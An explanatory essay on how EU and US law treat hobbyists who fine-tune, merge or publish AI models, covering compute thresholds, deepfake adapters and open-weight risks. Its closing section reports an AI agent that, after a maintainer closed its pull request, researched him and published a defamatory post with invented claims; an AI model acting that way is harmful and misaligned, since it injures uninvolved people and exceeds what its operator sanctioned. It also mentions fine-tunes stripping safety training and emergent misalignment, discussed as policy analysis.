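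The number of parameters appears on both sides and cancels out, so for ordinary training the rule depends only on the amount of training data. The hobbyist would have to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, here 5 trillion. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that people who modify small models don't face a stricter rule than people who modify large ones. Hobbyists who use LoRA are if anything further below the threshold, because the rule of thumb assumes that training adjusts every parameter.

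Many developers don't publish their models' training compute. If the modifier can't find or estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. The sea-story model is still about 23,000 times below the lower threshold.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, and their copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the same full duties of risk assessment, incident reporting and security as the company that built the original.

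The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. In its *General FAQ*, it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission's guidelines are not binding law. They describe how it will enforce the Act, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can also change the threshold fraction without asking the European Parliament.

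Like the 51 percent rule for homebuilt planes, the one-third rule measures a person's share of the work, but an AI hobbyist would lose an exemption by doing too much of the training, while a homebuilder gains one by doing most of the building. The rules differ because aviation officials worry about companies posing as amateurs, and the Commission needs to know when a model has become someone else's responsibility.

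### Small changes, large effects

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, who studies operations management at Oxford, make the best case against relying on the amount of computing used. They argue that the amount of training is a poor guide to how much riskier a model has become. Even brief fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow material makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Someone can also do harm on purpose by fine-tuning a model on little data.

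Their example is an organization that builds a chatbot by fine-tuning a model with systemic risk on hate speech. The organization uses too little computing power to become a provider, the original developer didn't do the fine-tuning, and a chatbot isn't a high-risk system, so the Act might not require anyone to check the result for safety.

Hacker and Holweg consider three approaches. Regulators could presume that every fine-tune is substantial until its author proves otherwise, which fits the Act's focus on risk but demands testing that small developers can't do. They could use the one-third rule alone, which is simple but misses the hate bot. Hacker and Holweg prefer to keep the one-third rule and add "consequence scanning," a short structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if they crossed the compute threshold or if the review showed major new risks.

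Under this test, fine-tuning on well-kept industrial data would normally pass, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. Fine-tuning on news reports might also fail, because the model could falsely accuse real people of crimes. The test would also cover some changes that involve no training. A system that looks up documents while it answers would normally pass if it searched an ordinary company archive, but probably not if it searched a nuclear regulator's files.

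Their criticism is right about the hate bot, and the extra review would work well for people who know they are making something dangerous. It would do less to prevent accidents. Training data that causes emergent misalignment can look harmless, so a hobbyist who reads through it and thinks about the consequences may see nothing wrong. Finding the problem requires testing the finished model, which is the burden Hacker and Holweg wanted to spare small developers.

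The Commission's justification for the one-third threshold partly answers this objection. The Commission argued that the developer of a model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee the effects of such large modifications. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of many smaller ones and should allow for them when assessing the original model. The developers of the most advanced open-weight models therefore have to consider hate-speech fine-tunes in advance. But this doesn't apply to ordinary models, like the 8-billion-parameter one on the hobbyist's PC, because their developers have no duty to assess risk.

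Consequence scanning would not cover most hobbyists either. It changes who counts as having made a new model, but someone must also supply the model commercially to be a provider. A hobbyist who uploads one hateful model for fun might fail the review and still have no duties under the chapter on general-purpose models.

Other laws can still apply. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A victim could still sue the hobbyist for negligence under national law, though few hobbyists could pay large damages.

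### Modifications on top of modifications

The guidelines are also unclear about how to count compute when a model is modified more than once. Suppose one company fine-tunes an open-weight model using 20 percent of the compute used to train it and publishes the result, and a second company adds another 20 percent. Neither crosses the threshold alone, but their combined 40 percent does. The Commission compares the compute for "the modification" with that of "the original model" but doesn't explain whether the original is the first model in the chain or the latest. Nor does it explain whether a developer who retrains the same model every month has to add up the runs.

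The final rules on modifiers omit a partial safeguard that was in the consultation draft. According to Hacker and Holweg, the draft would also have made a modifier a provider if the modification took the total compute past 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. They approved because this would have stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk rules by splitting the training among themselves.

The one-third rule hardly matters for home fine-tuning, since it would take about 170,000 successive sea-story runs to use a third of the original compute. It is harder to apply to merging. Averaging two 8-billion-parameter models takes about 16 billion operations, which a home computer does in seconds. But when the Commission decides whether a model has systemic risk, it counts the compute that went into all the models in a merge. If officials counted the same way for the one-third rule, a merge could exceed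 the threshold immediately. Hobbyists usually merge two versions of the same base model, so the answer would depend on whether officials counted the base model's training once or twice. The Commission presumably doesn't intend to make someone a provider for a few seconds of averaging, which would be absurd, but a sentence in the guidelines would settle the question.

### Enforcement since August 2026

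The duties on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office can now request documents, test models, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for an individual is €15 million. Any fine must be proportionate. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a hobbyist working from an older base model may not get its documentation for some time.

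According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve. The European Commission's help site for the Act describes these talks mainly as a way to work with developers of the most advanced models on systemic risk. This seems the right place to start, since a single failure in one of those models could affect far more people than a hobbyist's upload.

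Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly but shares enforcement of the Act with other bodies. A national authority would normally supervise the hobbyist's chat app, which is built on another developer's model. Authorities in different countries could easily disagree about when a donation button makes an app commercial.

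The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended the Act just before enforcement began. It took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. Apps already on the market that generate text, images, audio or video had until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output. That deadline has passed, so the duty now applies to older open-source apps as well as new ones.

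The omnibus did not change the exclusions for personal use, research and open source, or the rules for general-purpose models. It extended some of the relief for small businesses to small mid-caps, the EU's term for companies that have outgrown small-business status. It added nothing specifically for individuals.

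## American frontier-AI laws: thresholds that leave hobbyists out

American AI law has no amateur category either. California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models, but only those that use an enormous amount of computing. Like the impulse limits for rockets, these thresholds apply regardless of purpose. Hobbyists fall outside the laws because their projects are small.

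### SB 1047 and the $10 million fine-tune

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Developers of the largest models would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut their models down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. Those harms included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

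The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become a developer, with all the same duties, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

The bill applied to individuals as well as companies, so it could in theory have covered a hobbyist. But a gaming card would need about 24,000 years to reach the bill's fine-tuning threshold, and doing the same work on rented A100 chips at $1.50 an hour would have cost about $83 million.

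The $10 million floor therefore made little difference at 2024 prices, but it could have mattered later. From 2027 a state agency could have changed both compute thresholds, while the dollar amounts would have moved only with inflation. However far the agency lowered the fine-tuning threshold, nobody who spent less than $10 million would have counted as a developer. An earlier draft lacked the floor, and a California Assembly committee's analysis of that draft lists only the compute test for fine-tuners.

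### Who would have answered for a small change

Suppose a hobbyist in Fresno had downloaded a covered open-weight model, removed its safety training with a few hours of fine-tuning, and published the result, and someone had then used it to attack the power grid. The hobbyist would have been far below the threshold, so the question is whether the original developer would have been responsible for the modified copy.

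Legislators clearly wanted SB 1047 to cover modified models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Guide to SB 1047* that the original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tune that cost less than $10 million. The bill did this through the term "covered model derivative," which also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Developers could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause critical harm, and their testing had to allow for later modifications.

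The final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this made the Fresno model neither a covered model nor a derivative, probably because of a drafting error made when legislators added the $10 million floor. The original developer might still have been liable, because the bill also covered harms that the original model "materially enabled," but a court would have had to decide.

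The fine-tuning threshold did little to reassure open-source developers. Hobbyists depend on companies being willing to publish weights, and a company can't control what strangers do with a published model. Meta argued that the bill would discourage open releases by making developers answer for things outside their control. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune that the shutdown requirement would make people reluctant to build on open models, for fear that someone would switch those models off.

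The bill's text addresses Li's objection fairly well. It required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, not copies on other people's PCs. Meta's objection was stronger, since a company that published a covered model would have faced more legal risk than one that kept its weights private.

Supporters replied that the bill required only reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and only from developers who could afford it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's best-known researchers, were among those who called the bill a bare minimum. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

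Both sides had a point. Williams and colleagues expect that governments will need to make original developers guard against dangerous modifications, because the people who modify models are so numerous and varied. They also warn that original developers can't predict every change, and that such a rule may lead them to restrict modification too much. SB 1047 would have spared hobbyists any duties of their own, at the risk of leaving them with fewer models to modify.

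Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

### The laws that passed

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use much of the same wording.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations." A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The law sets no threshold for training cost. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

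All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Large ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws. These are the main differences, along with one in the definitions:

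| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with risk plans and audits from 2028 |
| A frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model and | "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing | Same as California | Does so "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" |
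| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

As legislators negotiated, the laws became less likely to cover small developers. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original RAISE Act had a $100 million cost test, as SB 1047 did. The original act also covered models made by distillation, which means training a model to imitate a more capable one. New York dropped both provisions in 2026.

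None of the definitions mentions hobbyists. The closest thing to an exemption by type of person is in the New York State Senate (2026) bill, which excludes accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. An independent researcher doing the same work at home is not excluded, though hardly anyone could afford to work on the scale the bill covers.

A June 2026 federal executive order set up a voluntary process for government review of new frontier models. The order left the compute threshold to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

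### Whose computing counts

These definitions could unintentionally cover a hobbyist. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A hobbyist rents a few chips for a weekend, fine-tunes the model on sea stories, and uploads the result. The fine-tuning accounts for about a hundred-millionth of the total computing.

All three laws count the computing used for "the original training run" together with later fine-tuning and other "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the total as cumulative. On that reading, the sea-story version is also a frontier model, though it is less clear whether its maker is a frontier developer.

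According to Curl's *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025), SB 53 seems to count the computing used to train a base model toward the total of whoever fine-tunes it. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen extensively. If it fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it might become a large frontier developer and have to publish a plan for catastrophic risk. Alibaba hadn't disclosed how much computing it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor the state would know for sure whether Airbnb qualified.

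Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that someone who fine-tunes another company's model isn't a frontier developer, because the definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute, and a fine-tuner hasn't used that much. A reader disagreed in the comments, quoting the bill's sentence that adds the original training run to the total.

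The newsletter's reading of the California law is the better one. If the base model's computing counted against everyone who modified the model, the words about what the person has used would have almost no effect. The sentence about adding up computing still has a purpose, because it stops a company from splitting its own training into an initial run and a long round of fine-tuning, each below 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's definition has the same words, so the same argument applies there.

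The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* excludes hobbyists less clearly because it leaves out the phrase about what the person has used. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and those specifications include computing power from the original training run. Fine-tuning is a kind of training, so a hobbyist who fine-tunes a frontier model comes close to fitting the definition.

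Latham & Watkins call the three states' definitions "materially identical," and Illinois legislators probably thought so too. A court could decide that a hobbyist must personally use the required computing for the law to apply. But California's wording would have made that requirement much clearer, and Illinois could easily add it.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers in New York. That covers someone who adds a chat window, but the list doesn't mention changing the weights, so it doesn't fully settle whether someone who does that is a frontier developer.

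A hobbyist who did count as a frontier developer would have few duties. They would have to publish a report giving a web address, a way to contact them, the model's release date, the languages and output types it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A model card, the page that normally describes a model on Hugging Face, can serve as the report. Someone who kept the sea-story model at home would not have to publish a report, because the duty applies only when the developer makes the model available to others. The hobbyist would also have to report critical safety incidents, which might be hard to detect in other people's copies of the model.

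In California and New York, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules. Counting the computing used to train the base model toward the threshold would therefore be a nuisance for a hobbyist but a serious burden for a company like Airbnb.

If the computing used to train the original model isn't counted, a company could build a business on fine-tuned versions of powerful open-weight models and have no obligations under these laws. Curl suggests counting all the computing but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. Hobbyists would still be exempt, but officials would have to decide what "substantial" means. The EU's one-third rule avoids some of this difficulty.

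### The case for a number

In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, make a good case for compute thresholds. They were responding to a report on AI policy that Newsom had commissioned. They concede that any threshold is partly arbitrary, but so is a speed limit of 65 miles per hour instead of 66.

In their view, computing power is a good measure because it correlates strongly with what a model can do and is hard to game, since developers who want the most capable models have to use a lot of it. It is also clearer than a test of capability or risk, because most developers are so far above or below the line that they know which side they are on. This clarity matters most to hobbyists such as the sea-story author, who trains far below the American threshold and doesn't need a lawyer to confirm it.

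Weil and colleagues recommend compute only as a first filter, combined with tests of what a model can do. They also suggest explicit exemptions for groups such as small businesses and open-source developers. Officials could later narrow the open-source exemption, but only by showing that open models materially raised a specific risk, that milder measures wouldn't work, and that the new restriction was no broader than necessary. Such an exemption would protect hobbyists more securely than a compute threshold, which an agency or legislature can change without considering them.

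Revenue thresholds are harder to defend. Out of Control points out that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it," and adds that such thresholds can discourage companies from growing past them. Kaplow makes a similar argument about small polluters. The revenue test spares people the most expensive duties when they can't pay for them, but the compute threshold already spares every hobbyist, so the revenue test mainly helps startups.

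### What falling costs do to a fixed line

A compute threshold stays at 10²⁶ FLOP while developers learn to do more with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

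Epoch's figure measures the cost of using models, which also falls when chips get cheaper, so it doesn't directly measure training. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability probably falls more slowly. If this falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁶/rᵗ FLOP after t years. A gaming card can do about 10²⁰ FLOP in a month. Training a model with today's frontier abilities would come within reach of that card in a little over five years if r = 13, and in 12 to 13 years if r = 3.

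Both figures are crude, since a gaming card also lacks the memory to train a large model, and either rate could change. But people can clearly build more capable models each year without coming near the threshold. Hobbyists don't have to wait for home training to become practical, because they can fine-tune an open-weight model that someone else has trained.

A cost threshold can leave models out even sooner. At $1.50 an hour for an A100 chip, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $280 million. If the price fell by two thirds, a model trained with just over 10²⁶ FLOP would cost less than SB 1047's $100 million threshold, and the bill would no longer have covered it, even though the model and its risks were the same.

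Distillation widens the gap because, as Curl points out, a developer could train a large model and distill its abilities into a smaller one that takes far less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. SB 53 doesn't clearly cover the smaller model.

A fixed compute threshold can also come to cover too many models. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, many models above the threshold may be unremarkable. Weil and colleagues warn that a threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time.

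Regular updating is the obvious remedy, and Weil and colleagues consider it perhaps the most important part of an AI law. They criticize the final SB 1047 for adjusting only for inflation, but this criticism overlooks the agency's power to change the compute figures from 2027. Under SB 53, which is more cautious, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but can only make recommendations to the legislature. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered. The department invited public suggestions on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page until June 1, 2026.

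The department's instructions are to keep the definition aimed at "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development." As the frontier advances, that points toward raising the threshold, which would leave more capable models below it. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

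According to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, one draft of SB 1047 also covered any model expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 would have. This threshold would have stayed at a constant level of ability as training became cheaper, so the law would have covered more people each year, perhaps eventually including hobbyists. Most of them couldn't have run the tests needed to find out whether their models were covered. Legislators replaced the provision with the combined test of compute and cost. That was the right choice for a law meant to leave hobbyists alone, but it removed the provision that would have stayed useful the longest.

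### The right to compute

Some states have instead limited what their governments may restrict. Montana's Right to Compute Act, enacted in April 2025, allows state and local governments to restrict people's private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts use a similar test, called strict scrutiny, for laws that infringe on fundamental rights, and governments often fail it.

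The act counts software as well as hardware as computing resources, so it protects a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on a home computer. The protection also covers companies and, unlike the exemptions for radio or aircraft, doesn't depend on passing an exam, doing most of the work or staying unpaid.

Montana still left a good deal open to regulation. The act's examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud and deception, protecting people from someone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances caused by data centers. It also requires organizations that let AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. The act protects only lawful purposes, so it is no defense for a person who uses a model to commit a crime.

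The act is less clear about publishing a model. A hobbyist could argue that uploading weights counts as using a computer, and that the act mentions free expression as well as property. The state could answer that the act protects private use, and that an upload to a public website isn't private.

The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, has since published its own version. Legislators in Ohio and New Hampshire have proposed similar measures, including an amendment to New Hampshire's constitution. An amendment would be much stronger than Montana's act, an ordinary statute that a later legislature can amend or repeal. None of these measures can stop Congress or federal agencies from regulating AI.

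A Montana law modeled on SB 53 would probably survive, because requiring a few large companies to publish safety plans hardly restricts anyone's private use of a computer. If Montana required hobbyists to pass an exam before running a model at home, as radio amateurs must before transmitting, the state would have to show that no milder rule would work. A rule that AI agents must identify themselves when they write to strangers would be much more likely to survive than the exam requirement, because it is narrow and aimed at deception.

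## Published fine-tunes and personal agents: where hobby AI reaches other people

The EU and American thresholds leave hobbyists out because hobby projects use very little computing. That is a good reason only if small projects rarely hurt other people, and the evidence on this is thin. Williams and colleagues describe verifiable cases of people causing concrete harm by modifying models as "surprisingly scarce." The main exception is fake images of real people. Williams and colleagues think cases may be scarce because it is hard to trace an injury to a modification and reporters covering misuse rarely look into which model someone used.

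### Image models of real people

LoRA adapters work on image models as well as text models. Someone can train one on photographs of a particular person and then use it to generate new pictures of that person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, counted the published models of this kind.

Civitai is a website where people share image models. Uploaders use the "Celebrity" tag for models that depict an identifiable person, whose name is usually in the model's title. By the end of 2024 the site had 34,439 models with this tag, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four fifths of these models were LoRA adapters. Some of the people depicted weren't famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

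The researchers collected 15,349 variants of two families of open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They read the names and descriptions and found about 2,000 variants made to depict real people, 96 percent of which depicted women. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December about 44 percent of new Flux adapters on Civitai were of real people.

Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they inferred what the models were for. About 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy," but well under one percent had "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). These figures probably understate the sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to be discreet. Downloads are a poor measure of abuse, since one person may never use a model and another may make thousands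 of pictures with it. The study is strong evidence that such models were easy to get, but much weaker evidence of how many people were harmed.

Most of these models look like amateur work. Many uploaders reported using as few as 20 photographs, and online tutorials advertised training times of about 15 minutes on a good home graphics card. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. Nearly half of those accounts had uploaded just one model, though one had uploaded 975.

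Civitai let users tip one another, and the tips for all these models totaled about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model. Some uploaders may have earned money elsewhere, but a law covering only paid work would probably have missed most of them.

### What the hosting sites allowed

Hugging Face's rules prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. Researchers still found almost 200 models of real people on the site, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent. Hugging Face seemed to act mostly when someone complained.

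Civitai's rules had a larger gap. They banned suggestive portrayals of real people, but in practice the ban covered only the pictures on the site, not what a model could produce on someone's own computer. An uploader could comply by illustrating the model with modest pictures.

The site was much stricter about child abuse images. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for making them and was removing five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make photorealistic images of minors, which suggests that a hosting site can keep out much of what it looks for. They recommend that sites ban the small group of people who upload most of the deepfake models, and that they ask for evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person. Providing that evidence wouldn't be much trouble for a hobbyist who trains a model on their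 own face.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had reposted more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face. A site can act faster than a legislature, but it can't recall copies already downloaded, and its ban doesn't apply to other sites.

### Laws that apply to hobbyists and companies alike

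Hawkins and colleagues noted that the United States had no federal ban on making such images. Soon afterward, in May 2025, the Take It Down Act became law. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including realistic images made with AI, or to threaten to do so. When the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. The law has no exception for people who publish as a hobby or without pay.

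The criminal part took effect immediately. Sites that host users' content had until May 19, 2026, to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission now enforces this duty.

But the act covers pictures, not models. A person who uploads an adapter trained on photos of a neighbor doesn't clearly break the act until somebody publishes an intimate image, and the 48-hour rule doesn't clearly require a site to remove the adapter used to make that image. The act also doesn't cover someone who makes a picture and keeps it private.

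The United Kingdom has gone further with child abuse images. Its Crime and Policing Bill included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A hobbyist can commit the offence by keeping such a model on a home computer, without using or sharing it. The bill became an act in 2026, though offences in such acts often start later, on dates that ministers choose.

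A ban on possession also affects people who want to make models safer, since checking whether a model can produce illegal images may be illegal. The government amended the bill so that it could authorize AI developers and child protection groups to do this testing. An unaffiliated hobbyist is unlikely to get such permission, which seems acceptable given what the tests involve.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, even if nobody else ever sees it.

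The EU's ban on AI systems for making child abuse images or nonconsensual sexual images of real people took effect on December 2, 2026. It may not apply to many individuals, because the AI Act leaves out most noncommercial supply and purely personal use. The ban may also not cover an adapter on its own, because an adapter may not count as an AI system.

National criminal law has to deal with these cases. Child abuse images are already illegal across the EU. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 14, 2027 to criminalize sharing sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. The directive applies equally to amateurs.

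### How much a hobbyist can add

Light fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the person doing it doesn't intend to. How much this matters depends on what the underlying model can do, and the best open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

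The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is about half a year behind closed models. It is the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills.

Moonshot tried to limit the danger before it released K3.1 Pro by removing hacking-related material from the training data and exercises while keeping general programming, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without these precautions. Moonshot said it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

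The filtering helped only somewhat. The company itself reported that the new model still did better on the test than its predecessor. Moonshot probably couldn't have removed much more without making the model worse at ordinary programming, which uses many of the same skills.

Few hobbyists can run a model like this, with about 3 trillion parameters, at home. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up around 1.5 terabytes, which would fill more than 60 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Hobbyists can rent the hardware by the hour, but modifying the strongest open-weight models is still mainly work for companies and well-funded groups.

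Researchers disagree about how much open-weight models add to existing risks of misuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fair assessment has to compare an open model with the alternatives, such as a search engine or a closed model. The paper reviews research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and finds it insufficient to establish how much risk open models add. This does not mean the added risk is low.

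*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of low added risk. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what open-weight models could do.

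OpenAI had a stake in this result, although it also had far more money and expertise than any hobbyist would. The larger problem is that open-weight models have improved a great deal since 2025, so a result about gpt-oss gives little reassurance about a modified K3.1 Pro.

The comparison leads to a different conclusion for sexual deepfakes, where open models add a fairly clear risk. People could already fake such pictures in Photoshop, but it took skill. The companies behind closed image models usually filter requests and outputs, while people running an open model at home can leave the filters out. The models that created this risk were much weaker than today's best.

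Hobbyists also do a lot of useful work. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote the first version of llama.cpp in an evening in March 2023 so that a language model could run on a laptop. It became one of the main programs for running models at home, and the project also produced the GGUF file format. People who use llama.cpp can keep private documents off company servers. Williams and colleagues write that people who modify models sometimes find safety problems and develop fixes.

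Small organizations benefit from the same freedom. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. It also describes a model that lets East African farmers diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. Strict rules on modifying models would probably affect this work too, even though it isn't a hobby.

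### The agent that attacked a volunteer

The best-documented case of a personal agent harming a stranger began on February 10, 2026. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python programming library for drawing charts, downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to accept, were getting a lot of poor code written with AI, so matplotlib required every contribution to involve a human who understood the changes.

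An account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change meant to make some of the code faster. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. Within hours, the agent had researched him online and published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the post accused him by name of prejudice against AI, attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as facts.

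Nobody knew whose agent it was. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh used GitHub's public records to show that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack up and kept proposing changes to other projects.

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and never publicly accepted responsibility under their own name. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's identity and location but decided not to publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. The operator shut the agent down at Shambaugh's request.

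The Shamblog also published an explanation from the operator, who called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, write a blog and manage its own schedule, and usually answered its questions with instructions like "you respond, dont ask me." The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional."

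The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The file contained no order to attack anyone and no trick to get around the model's safeguards. This is probably the most important detail for judging hobby agents, because many people could write a file like that without expecting trouble.

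The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak their personal data, but this did nothing to protect Shambaugh. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports that they rotated among models from different companies. No single company could see everything the agent was doing, so none was well placed to notice the problem.

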